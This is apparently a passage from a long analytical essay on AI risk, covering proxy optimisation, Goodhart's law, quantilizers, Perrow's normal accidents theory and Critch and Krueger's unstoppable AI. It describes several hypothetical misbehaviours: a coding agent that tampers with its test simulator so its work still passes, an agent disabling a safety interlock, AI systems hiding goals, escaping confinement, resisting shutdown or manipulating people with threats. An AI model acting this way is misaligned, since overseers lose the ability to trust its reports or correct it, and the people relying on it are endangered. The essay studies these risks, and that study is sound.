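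Unlike the content site, whose floors are at zero, a simpler example from the philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* can illustrate such an unlimited loss. People value happiness x and beauty y equally, so true utility is x + y. A state is possible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. A world that starts with 3 of each has a true utility of 6. With floors at zero, optimisation takes it to about 4.25 happiness and no beauty, for a true utility of about 4.25. If the floor under beauty is −100 instead, the machine will lower beauty to −100 to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and true utility will be about −96.

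### How much the theorems prove

Neth thinks proxy optimisation often ends badly, but he doesn't think Theorem 2 explains why. The theorem covers only what would happen if a floor were low enough, and real floors may not be that low. If his world starts with 2 of each, optimising happiness raises its utility from 4 to 4.25. People would have preferred a mixture, but they are still better off than before.

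The compactness condition also rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth finds this implausible because proxies can fail even when the worst possible outcome is only moderately bad. He suggests a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Given Theorem 1, this implies that fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

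Actual Balance is easier to believe, because it requires only that at least one thing missing from the objective matters a lot. It is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The content site doesn't meet the condition, because a site with no diversity could still reach a utility of 17.3 by dividing users' attention equally among the other three attributes. Its utility still ends at 14.1, because the proxy omits two attributes and both fall to zero.

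The theorems have two further limits that are harder to repair. They describe the end of the process but don't show how soon the harm begins, so a proxy might be useful for years. They also cover only proxies that leave something out completely, not those that include everything people value but get the relative importance wrong.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. Its objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but if the balance between them is wrong, the AI can still sacrifice satisfaction completely to make more meals. The paper proves that if people place a low value on some state where no attribute, such as customer satisfaction, can increase without another decreasing, then there is an objective that increases with every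 attribute and still leads to that state.

In this example, including every attribute, even with inaccurate weights, is much safer than leaving one out, but the size of the error matters a great deal. If the content site's designers include all four attributes but count revenue and engagement quality double, full optimisation produces a true utility of 19.0 out of a possible 20. If they count those two ten times over, it produces 15.5, slightly less than the site had at the start.

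### Optimising power at a railway junction

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the machine always optimises as far as possible. Cross and colleagues instead treat optimising power as a number, k, which can be zero or more. Their optimiser takes a starting distribution over states of the world and a value function g, and it returns a new distribution. With k = 0 nothing changes. As k grows, the expected value of g never falls, and with unlimited power almost all the probability ends up on states where g is close to its maximum. One optimiser that fits this definition uses the Boltzmann formula, which physicists use to describe how particles spread over energy levels:

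new probability of x = p(x)·e^(k·g(x)) ÷ the sum of p(y)·e^(k·g(y)) over all states y

Here p is the starting distribution. States that score well on g gain probability, and they gain it faster as k increases.

Cross and colleagues apply their definitions to a railway junction, where an agent controls two switches and two trains are approaching. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 if only the second turns and 0.4 if only the first turns. If both turn, they crash, which people value at 0. The agent's value function matches people's except that it assigns the crash a value of 1.0.

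If all four states are equally likely at the start, the Boltzmann formula gives these results:

| Optimising power | Chance of a crash | Expected human value | Expected human value if a crash is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.006 | 0.90 |

The agent's error is hardly noticeable at a power of 1, but at 50 the trains almost always crash. Cross and colleagues suggest that an AI's power might grow through recursive self-improvement, but the formula works the same way wherever the power comes from. A very simple program that tried all four settings and kept the best one would have unlimited optimising power over this junction.

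The last column shows the effect of an interlock, a device outside the agent's control that prevents both trains from turning at once. The agent's value function is as wrong as before, but the error no longer matters because the crash isn't among the options. More optimising power now makes the outcome better for passengers. However, the interlock has to cover every disastrous state, so somebody has to identify those states in advance. It also has to stay out of the agent's reach, because the crash becomes an option again if the agent can find a way to disable it.

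The starting distribution also matters. Suppose the crash begins with a probability of one in a million and the other three states share the rest equally. At a power of 50, the chance of a crash is still about 1 in 2,000, and expected human value has risen from 0.67 to 0.90. The chance of a crash reaches one half at a power of about 127 and exceeds 99.9% at 200. Over the first part of that range, the operators would have good reason to think a stronger optimiser was safer.

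Testing might catch the error first, but Cross and colleagues proved that the tests would have to be extremely strict. They considered tests that check whether the agent's values match people's in all but a certain fraction of states. If people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic value function can pass if the test tolerates disagreement about even one state. Ruling out all disagreement is manageable with four states, but a junction with 20 switches has more than a million. For a continuous world, they proved that some catastrophic value function will pass any test that allows some disagreement, however little. They construct one by copying people's values almost everywhere and adding a narrow spike at the worst possible state.

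Cross and colleagues admit that this construction is "not particularly natural". They show that catastrophic value functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. They expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. This seriously limits the result. It's hard to see why an agent would learn to prefer trains that run straight on and also value a crash above everything else.

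A more ordinary mistake is to reward a means as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that learns from her choices may conclude that she likes the taste. The paper then describes a world with three states and two actions. The goal is very valuable, but the agent can't reach it often and must pass through an unpleasant preparatory state to get there.

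Suppose the goal is worth 20 points, the agent can reach it about once in 100 steps, and each step of preparation costs 1 point. If the designers mistakenly reward preparation with 1 point, preparing forever earns 1 point a step, while reaching the goal as often as possible earns only about 0.2 a step. Preparing forever is then the best policy by the designers' measure but the worst by the true one. The paper also proves that a common method of learning from human choices can produce this kind of error. The error is much more believable than mistakenly giving the worst state a very high reward, and a system that can do only two things can turn it into the worst available outcome.

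### Goodhart's law

Economists and policy-makers call what happens to the content site Goodhart's law. Its best-known wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the law to a remark that the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. Keith Hoskin later reworded it, and Marilyn Strathern popularised his version.

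Goodhart's law is too sweeping, because many measures stay useful after they become targets. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is the error, and ask what happens to G as someone selects for ever higher M. The effect on G depends heavily on how large the rare errors are.

Suppose first that the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution, as people's heights do, with values far from the average extremely rare. If the two are independent and the goal has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1, the goal rises by about 0.8 for each extra point of the measure. The measure becomes less useful for telling candidates apart near the top, but choosing high scorers still leads to better results on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case.

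If the error has a heavy tail, as wealth does, a few values are far larger than the rest, and a very high score probably comes from a huge error. Majka and El-Mhamdi work through an example in which the largest errors also tend to occur where the goal is low. The goal averages 1 across all candidates but, with one choice of parameters, only about 0.0001 among those scoring above 100. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a related effect. If the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, a higher score tends to go with a worse result among the top scorers.

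In both cases the selection could be as simple as sorting a list. The result depends on the kind of mistake the measure makes, so an engineer who wants to know whether a narrow system is safe to optimise should look more at the measure's rare, very large errors than at its average accuracy.

Intelligence matters for one form of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms that tend to appear in turn as optimisation gets stronger. In the regressional form, selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. In the causal form, the measure and the goal are correlated, but neither causes the other. For example, good answers may tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it better. In the extremal form, optimisation reaches unusual conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal. A sorting program can run into any of these three. In the adversarial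 form, something manipulates the measure on purpose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured overoptimisation in trained language models, notes that those models were not capable enough for this form.

### Optimising less hard

If strong optimisation is the problem, one answer is to use less of it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a design for this called a quantilizer, proposed by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top 10%, say, instead of taking the best. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one.

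Picking from the top 10% of the ordinary distribution makes any action at most ten times as likely, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. With the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times. Suppose human signallers send both trains into a crash once in a million decisions. If the value function ranks the crash first, a system that always takes the best-scoring option would crash the trains every time, but a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of the signallers' choices would, even then, do so at most ten times in a million.

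The guarantee depends on how safe the starting distribution is. If all four settings of the switches are equally likely in that distribution, a quantilizer that picks from the top half causes a crash half the time. Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

They also give up some of what makes optimisation useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation as a general safety measure because restricting a system's planning everywhere would significantly reduce its performance. It describes limiting how far ahead training rewards a system for planning as more promising. That is a reasonable judgement for a company that sells capable AI systems, but the operator of a railway junction might gladly accept the lower performance.

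Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other remedies. One is for the machine to hold every omitted attribute at its present level, so that any gain in the proxy would be a real gain. But on the content site, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units of attention. If the machine couldn't change them, it couldn't improve anything. It would also somehow have to protect attributes that nobody had specified.

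The other remedy is for people to keep changing the objective. At each step, they find which attributes would add the most utility per unit of resources and have the machine raise those. The content site's designers would begin with revenue and engagement quality, see that all four attributes mattered equally once each had reached 5, and stop there with a utility of 20. The machine mustn't change the world faster than people can react, a requirement that Wiener's bottle factory failed to meet.

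Neth doubts that designers could usually do this, because they would have to measure the things that were too hard to measure in the first place. He suggests a less demanding approach called "chill optimization", in which designers run the best available proxy and switch the machine off when things get worse. This still works only if people notice the decline in time, know that the machine caused it, and the machine doesn't stop them from switching it off.

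### Would optimising the whole world take intelligence?

None of these theorems assumes general intelligence. They assume strong optimisation and that the optimiser's actions affect the things people care about. A simple program can meet both conditions on a website or at a railway junction. An existential catastrophe would require strong optimisation over a much larger part of the world, and it's much less clear that a simple program could achieve that.

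*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the clearest argument that an optimiser must be highly capable to cause a catastrophe. The paper studies agents with a fixed objective that scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. Under the paper's conditions, such an agent causes a catastrophe if it is capable enough, while simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective, and hardly any such arrangement would be good for people.

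They also prove a lower limit on how much information about human preferences a safe objective must contain. The limit is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case the first choices are unattainable. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the objective might need millions or billions of alternatives, which would make it impractical to write.

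That conclusion depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. Suppose the threshold for safety is 0.5 on their scale, optimising an arbitrary objective scores about 0.01, and even the most attainable outcome can be reached only one time in a billion. Their formula then requires about 2.3 billion bits (roughly 290 megabytes). AI companies train models on far more data than that, although only part of it is about what people value. The basic result also assumes that learning about one outcome gives no information about any other, which is too pessimistic. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption in a second theorem and argue that the limit would still be very large.

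Their claim that random behaviour is safe also needs a qualification. They give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it acts at random, it does little harm because it probably can't produce a change that the engineers will accept. But this is partly because the engineers check its changes. The agent at the railway junction controls the switches directly, and with no optimising power it crashes the trains a quarter of the time. An agent can therefore cause harm through incompetence alone when people give it direct control of something dangerous.

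The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) took this point further in *The Myth Of AI*, the essay that prompted Russell's remark. He imagined swarms of cheap drones that kill people, and argued that the problem is the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world. It makes little difference, in his view, whether terrorists, an AI or a random process controls the drones. This argument is persuasive about drones that somebody has already built and released, but less so about systems that can extend their own access.

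A capable version of the coding agent shows where intelligence begins to matter. Marklund and colleagues suppose that its objective is to reduce power cuts and to pass regular tests in a simulator. Most power cuts happen because safety devices shut equipment down when a reading gets too high, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that its software still passes, and the grid is at risk of a catastrophic blackout. Loosening the limits takes no intelligence if the engineers have let the program adjust them, because any decent search will find that looser limits score better. Altering the simulator does take intelligence, unless somebody has made that an option too, because the agent has to work out that the simulator is software it can change and that its own score depends on the simulator.

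Nobody has listed all the options for acting on the world, and a system couldn't find good ones by blind search, since even 300 yes-or-no decisions have about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. Some simple algorithms can handle problems with millions of variables, but only after people have written down the variables, the limits and the objective in a suitable form. To optimise strongly across many parts of the world that nobody has described in this way, a system would need to build its own model of them and keep correcting it as people reacted, which comes close to the definition of general intelligence.

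A system would probably need something like general intelligence to optimise the whole world from a limited starting position. But people can also extend a narrow optimiser's reach by connecting it to more and more of what they depend on. Neth points out that a system's lack of control over events may be what stops its pursuit of a proxy from doing its full damage. Each new connection removes some of that protection without making the program more intelligent.

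## How do complex, tightly connected systems cause accidents?

Connecting a program to more of what people depend on can cause harm even if no part of the system is optimising the wrong thing. Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that small, ordinary failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and that in some systems such a combination is bound to cause an accident eventually. His later encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Engineers therefore add alarms, back-ups and reserves, but Perrow's theory describes how several minor faults can get past all of these at once.

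### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory after an accident on 28 March 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The reactor had two water circuits. The primary circuit carried heat away from the radioactive core. The secondary circuit took over that heat, turned it into steam and drove the turbine. A *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents*, written for a university course, describes four failures:

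1. About a cupful of water leaked from seals in the equipment that purified the secondary water. This probably set off a false signal that stopped two pumps, so the secondary circuit no longer removed heat.
2. Emergency pumps started, but they were pushing against valves that someone had closed during maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have revealed this.
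3. The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel kept giving off heat, as it does for days. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve then stuck open.
4. A light on the control panel indicated that the relief valve had closed. In fact the light showed only that the control system had sent the order to close.

All this took 13 seconds. Water then escaped through the relief valve for 140 minutes, until the reactor had lost about a third of its coolant. Pumps began to flood the core with cold water, but readings suggested that a tank protecting the pipes from shocks was about to fill up. The operators had been trained to prevent that, so they cut the flow to the core, which was already short of water.

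More than half the core melted. Perrow thinks all of it could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident hadn't seen what was wrong. Three of the four failures had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's conclusion: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

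Three Mile Island is an imperfect example of Perrow's theory. In the purest kind of normal accident, nobody does anything seriously wrong, but Perrow writes that the people running the plant didn't appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He was more alarmed by the possibility that trying harder would only have delayed one.

### Complexity and coupling

Some arithmetic shows why that might be so. Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts, and each is out of order on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. Any particular four parts will all be out of order on the same day only once in a trillion days, but at least four parts somewhere in the plant will be out of order on about seven days a year. Most of these combinations are harmless, but with about 41 billion possible sets of four, nobody can check them all in advance.

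How much this matters depends on Perrow's two dimensions. The first is complexity, meaning how readily parts affect each other in unforeseen ways, and he calls systems with little of it "linear". The second is coupling, which is tight when a process can't wait and there is little to spare or substitute. His examples cover all four combinations:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
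| **Tight coupling** | A dam. Engineers can understand why one part failed, but they can't isolate it from the rest. | A nuclear power station. Faults combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. |
| **Loose coupling** | An assembly line. A fault in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. | A university. Surprises are common, but someone can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. |

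Normal accidents occur in systems that are both complex and tightly connected. A system can become less so, as air traffic control partly did when new rules kept aircraft further apart and narrow routes became feasible. But slack costs money, and Perrow reports that Canadian reactors, though more forgiving than American ones, are much less efficient.

Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are also hard to manage. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because there is little time to respond and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But complex systems need local control, because only the operators on the spot can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow doubted that an organisation could have both kinds of control.

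Adding safety devices doesn't necessarily help, because each one is another part that can fail or mislead. Princeton University Press's page for *Normal Accidents* cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. The political scientist Scott Sagan later argued that back-ups may do more harm than good. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) mention two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island whose conflicting readings added to the confusion.

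This warning applies well to devices that sense, signal or switch, but less to simple barriers. Hydrogen exploded at Three Mile Island 33 hours into the accident, producing about half the pressure that the containment building could withstand. The building held without relying on correct readings from other equipment.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Perrow suggested global financial markets as a recent addition to his list of risky systems. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The official account is the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), which the US futures regulator produced with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, later studied the records of every account that traded the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index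 of large American companies. One contract was worth about $50,000. The official report gives this sequence, in New York time:

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to offset the risk on shares it held. |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sold about 35,000 contracts. Some of the buyers sold shares at the same time, which carried the selling into the stock market. |
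| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini fell by more than 5%. |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed. The price steadied and soon began to rise. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. |
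| 3:08 | The E-mini was back almost to where it had been before the drop. |

The selling program followed a very simple rule. Its sales target each minute was 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Trading volume was in effect a proxy for how much the market could absorb, and a bad one. If traders exchanged 50,000 contracts in a minute, the target for the next minute would be 4,500. If they then passed the same contracts back and forth twice as fast, the target would rise to 9,000, even though no new buyer had appeared.

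Most of the other fast trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and hold very little. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The slower market makers, who also bought and resold during the day, never held more than 1,500. But longer-term investors wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors wanted to buy. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell further.

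The study's main finding is that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash statistically much as they had on the three previous days. Programs with no general intelligence produced the crash while doing what they normally did. People also contributed, since someone chose a rule with no price limit and some market makers stopped trading.

The pause was just as simple. The exchange's software stops trading when a chain of automatic orders is about to move the E-mini's price by more than six index points. Traders can then enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade goes through until an auction sets a new starting price. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said that the pause let traders supply the missing buy orders and so led to the recovery. CME had an interest in saying this, and Duffy (2010) told the US Senate on its behalf that its markets had "functioned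 properly" that day. But the timing supports CME's account of the pause, because the price had been falling for minutes and steadied as soon as trading restarted. The pause applied only to the futures market, and many individual shares kept falling after 2:45.

The official account leaves unclear how such a small selling program could have had such a large effect. According to Duffy, traders exchanged 5.7 million of these contracts that day, and the program accounted for little more than 1% of them. Menkveld (2017) suggests that the seller was cut off from buyers in other markets. Normally, traders called arbitrageurs buy where a price is low and sell where it is high, which connects a seller in one market to buyers in all the others. If they stop, a large seller can find only local buyers. INSEAD Knowledge reports that share prices on different exchanges had drifted apart just before the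 crash, and that the shares where this happened first were the first to crash. This doesn't prove that the broken links caused the fall, since both could have come from the same panic. If Menkveld is right, though, loosening the coupling between markets could make some accidents worse, because the links that carried the selling into the stock market also brought buyers to the seller.

### Why so few accidents become catastrophes

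Perrow thought catastrophes were rare for much the same reason as normal accidents, because many things have to go wrong together. In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Hundreds of plants with the same potential had existed for decades without another Bhopal. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad. Each lacked some condition needed for a catastrophe, such as a wind in the wrong direction or a crowd nearby that had no warning.

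A normal accident, such as a gas leak or a market crash, doesn't seek out victims or resist being stopped, so it could kill everyone only by getting past a great many obstacles by chance. A smaller disaster faces far fewer obstacles. Seventeen near-catastrophes in 20 years is nearly one a year, and the people living near those plants were protected mostly by luck.

### Applying the theory to AI

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, classed the AI of the time as complex but loosely coupled, because developers rarely fed one model's output into another. They expected future AI to be tightly coupled and thought a normal accident would eventually happen. One of their reasons was that AI systems had lost their internal checkpoints. Engineers could look for errors between the separate stages of older translation software, but a modern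 neural network does the whole translation at once.

They also added two dimensions. Unlike a reactor, an AI model is available to almost anyone, so failures can start in far more places. AI models are also incomplete, in that developers release them knowing that they work only some of the time. Both points seem right, but most of their examples are not normal accidents. A man in India starved after an automated system refused him food rations, but one wrong decision with nobody to correct it could explain his death, without any unexpected combination of faults.

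Williams and Yampolskiy turned Perrow's chart into a scoring method. They grade the coupling around an AI component as low, medium or high and its interactions as linear, moderate or complex, then use a table to convert the two grades into a level of accident risk. They also ask how soon an error takes effect, how easily people could correct it, how well they can see what the system is doing, and how often they check. They rated a robot vacuum cleaner as medium risk, with likely damage of a few hundred dollars at most. A footnote adds that a similar robot later became so tangled in a sleeping person's hair that paramedics had to remove it.

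They don't think these scores are enough for general AI. They quote an earlier paper's claim that failures of narrow AI matter about as much as other cybersecurity failures, "but for AGI it is fundamentally different". A narrow system can do harm only with the power people have given it. They reserve their top grade for humans and general AI, as systems that can hide their goals and want to escape confinement. Such a system could make itself harder to observe and correct, so the scores for observation and correction would become unreliable.

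This is a good reason to expect a difference in kind, but it depends on the system hiding its goals and escaping. Williams and Yampolskiy assume, without argument, that only a generally intelligent system would do these things. The evidence they had in 2021 was about much weaker systems. They found some malicious intent in eight of 92 incidents in a public database, and an AI could count as the malicious party in only two. In one, a video game opponent exploited a bug, and in the other, Wikipedia bots undid each other's edits.

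### Where an AI agent fits

AI agents that use software tools have made the 2023 placement out of date. Take an agent that looks after an online shop. It reads customers' emails, edits the website's code and issues refunds. A shop could set up the same agent in two ways, and on Williams and Yampolskiy's scales they might score like this:

| | The agent drafts, a person approves | The agent acts directly |
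|---|---|---|
| Time before an error takes effect | Hours | Seconds |
| Human attention | Every action | When a customer complains |
| Ease of correction | High | Low, once money or data has gone |
| Coupling | Low | High |
| Interactions | Complex | Complex |
| Accident risk | Medium | Catastrophic |

"Catastrophic" is the highest level in their table. They assess the possible damage separately, and for a small shop it might only be a bad week.

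The interactions are complex in both versions because one model handles everything. A sentence in a customer's email could change how the agent edits the code, although no engineer connected the two. Perrow calls links through a shared component, such as this model, common-mode connections, and he lists them among the features of a complex system. The owner may also learn what the agent has done mainly from the agent's summary. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, a summary could show that the agent issued a command but not whether the command worked.

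How tightly coupled the agent is depends on the owner. Bianchi and colleagues recommend a confirmation screen because waiting for a person puts slack back into the system. But Williams and Yampolskiy point out that people pay less attention to a system, and understand it less, as it becomes more automated. After approving 200 correct refunds in a row, the owner may approve the next one without reading it, which would make the agent almost as tightly coupled as if it acted alone. Connecting several such agents to each other would raise both scores.

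### Organisations that rarely have accidents

Research on high-reliability organisations offers a well-known alternative to Perrow's pessimism. It studies groups that have run hazardous equipment for long periods with very few serious accidents, such as the crews of the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, these groups put safety first, design carefully, keep back-ups, train constantly (often in simulators) and rely little on trial and error. They also seem to have solved Perrow's management problem by having leaders set shared goals and habits while people on the spot make the decisions. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson studies the same kinds of accidents as Perrow and, according to *High reliability organizations*, is also more optimistic than he is.

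Perrow's reply relies on Sagan, who compared the two theories against accidents and near misses in America's nuclear forces and found the optimistic one inadequate. Training in those forces was ineffective, and rivalry between groups often kept people from learning from accidents. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, adds that many of the military operations these researchers studied didn't have to balance safety against competing priorities. AI companies face such priorities, and Bianchi and colleagues worry that the pressure to release a product before competitors will lead them to neglect testing. A submarine crew can also practise for years on the same reactor, whereas an AI model's users may get a new version every few months.

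According to Williams and Yampolskiy, Shrivastava and colleagues try to reconcile the two theories by suggesting that they may describe different periods in the life of one organisation. A careful organisation starts out reliable, but a good safety record makes people complacent, and they gradually replace the written procedures with quicker ones. This does no visible harm until an emergency demands close coordination that nobody has practised. Shrivastava and colleagues also point out that an accident that is inevitable in theory may not matter if it's likely to take longer to happen than the system will be in use.

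### The Patriot failure

Ding, a political scientist, thinks both sides start their analysis too late, after an organisation has begun using its equipment. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot missile battery should have intercepted it. Army investigators blamed a timing error in the Patriot's software, which made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

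The Patriot was complex and tightly coupled, but its failure wasn't a normal accident, because people understood the fault and had a way to fix it. Better training for the soldiers wouldn't have fixed the problem. Ding blames the distance between the people who wrote the software and those who used it. He recommends involving users from the start of a design, when changes are still easy.

Perrow could accept all of this, since he says that failures of single components are preventable and vastly more common than normal accidents. But this makes his theory a less useful guide to what will go wrong, even in the systems where it should work best. In 2003, Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft and locked on to a third. Ding finds that Perrow's theory fits one of these incidents well, because several radars working close together had produced false missile tracks. But operators,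 and pilots who were afraid to fly near the Patriot, already knew well about most of its other problems in telling friend from foe.

### Can anyone test Perrow's theory?

It is often hard to tell whether an accident was "normal" in Perrow's sense. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after crew members wrongly reported that the climbing plane was descending towards them. By one reconstruction that Ding discusses, the ship's software had given the airliner a new tracking number and reassigned the old one to an American plane that was landing, so crew members who asked about the old number would have got information about the wrong aircraft. Someone could call this a freak combination of events, as Perrow's theory requires. Ding replies that the designers should have foreseen the danger of changing numbers without an alert. Both descriptions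 fit the facts, and the choice between them depends on what a reasonable designer would have expected.

Complexity is also hard to define. Williams and Yampolskiy admit that it is "ultimately subjective", since a process that baffles a beginner may seem simple to someone with experience. After an accident, the parts of almost any system seem to have interacted in surprising ways. Bianchi and colleagues write that Chernobyl happened very much as Perrow had outlined, but Perrow says that it wasn't a normal accident. He also excludes Bhopal, the Challenger space shuttle and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because in each case people made large, avoidable mistakes. Perrow's readers therefore can't always tell which disasters his theory covers.

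Perrow complains that investigators who find two suspicious conditions after an accident never look at the plants that had both conditions and ran safely. The same complaint applies to his theory. To test it, someone would have to place systems on his chart without knowing their safety records and then compare their accident rates.

The theory would also have to give a rate, because a prediction that accidents will happen "sooner or later" is compatible with any record. Suppose it predicted one normal accident for every 1,000 years that a reactor runs. When the Three Mile Island accident happened, reactors that large had run for a combined total of fewer than 35 years. Even if the prediction were right, there would be a 97% chance of no accident in 35 years, so a clean record would have been almost no evidence against it. That chance would fall to 5% only after about 3,000 years of operation.

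AI agents would be much easier to test. Researchers could record their predictions, then run thousands of copies of an agent in a simulated company, varying how quickly its actions take effect and how many tools it controls. If the fast, highly connected versions had no more accidents than the slow, separate ones, Perrow's theory would be wrong about AI agents.

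## Could an AI system without general intelligence become impossible to stop?

A normal accident usually ends once people have found the fault, because nothing in it works to keep the process going. The prepotent AI that Critch and Krueger describe in *ARCHES* would go on changing the world whatever people did about it. Their full definition has two conditions:

- **Impact.** Deploying the system would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting events such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
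- **Unstoppability.** No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all suddenly agreed that they should. Merely altering the form of the change doesn't count as stopping it.

In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch gave an example that meets only the impact condition. He imagined an AI that sold solar panels door to door so cheaply that the world hardly needed fossil fuels any more. This would transform energy and international politics, but people could stop the AI by not answering the door.

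Many things that are unstoppable in practice don't meet the definition. Nobody has managed to stop climate change, but Critch thinks humanity would succeed if everyone agreed to stop it. He thinks people could probably even give up electricity, though with great difficulty. Systems that people could switch off but never do are a separate problem of gradual loss of control.

Whether a system is unstoppable also depends on the people trying to stop it. Critch and Krueger point out that a war could make a system impossible to survive by destroying the resources people needed to control it, even if the software became no more intelligent.

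### Why not start from superintelligence?

*ARCHES* gives two reasons for not starting from superintelligence. Bostrom's definition requires scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skill, and Critch and Krueger think an AI could be dangerous without all three. They also think Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable depend on it being close to a rational agent, which they didn't want to assume. They instead look for "minimum viable existential risks", the smallest sets of abilities that would be enough to pose an existential risk. Critch said in the interview that he didn't want people to put off the problem until superintelligence arrived.

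Other researchers still start from superintelligence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a sudden loss of control with a superintelligent AI as the hazard. This AI doesn't have to intend harm, but it must be competent enough to carry out plans that end in catastrophe. The paper notes that discussions of this risk tend to include few concrete scenarios. Critch and Krueger's approach is more useful here because we can ask how much generality each specific ability requires.

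They name three such abilities: technological autonomy, social manipulation and fast replication. Critch said all three could make a system unstoppable without general superintelligence. That doesn't mean they could do so without general intelligence, which is a much lower bar.

### Technological autonomy

A technologically autonomous AI could do new, independent research better than the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined. Critch pictures a small factory that builds more factories, invents its own materials and makes robots to mine for more. If people tried to stop it, it could threaten them with weapons it had made.

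This takes nearly everything people mean by general intelligence. The system would need to handle geology, chemistry, electronics, transport and defence, and to do better research than any human team. It would come close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, though it might not meet it.

Someone might try to get the same result from many narrow systems, such as one that runs the mines and another that designs the materials. *ARCHES* counts any collection of automated decision-making units as an AI system, so together they would count as one. But when a mine flooded or a material failed, the collection would have to work around the problem. A collection that could do this across a whole economy would have general intelligence even if none of its parts did.

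### Social manipulation

An AI could also become unstoppable by manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources. Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust as a precedent, attributing it in large part to one man's highly influential speech and writing at a time of political unrest. Critch imagines an AI that wins public office through convincing speeches and then brokers deals between countries. Whenever people organise against it, it divides them again with private threats and offers.

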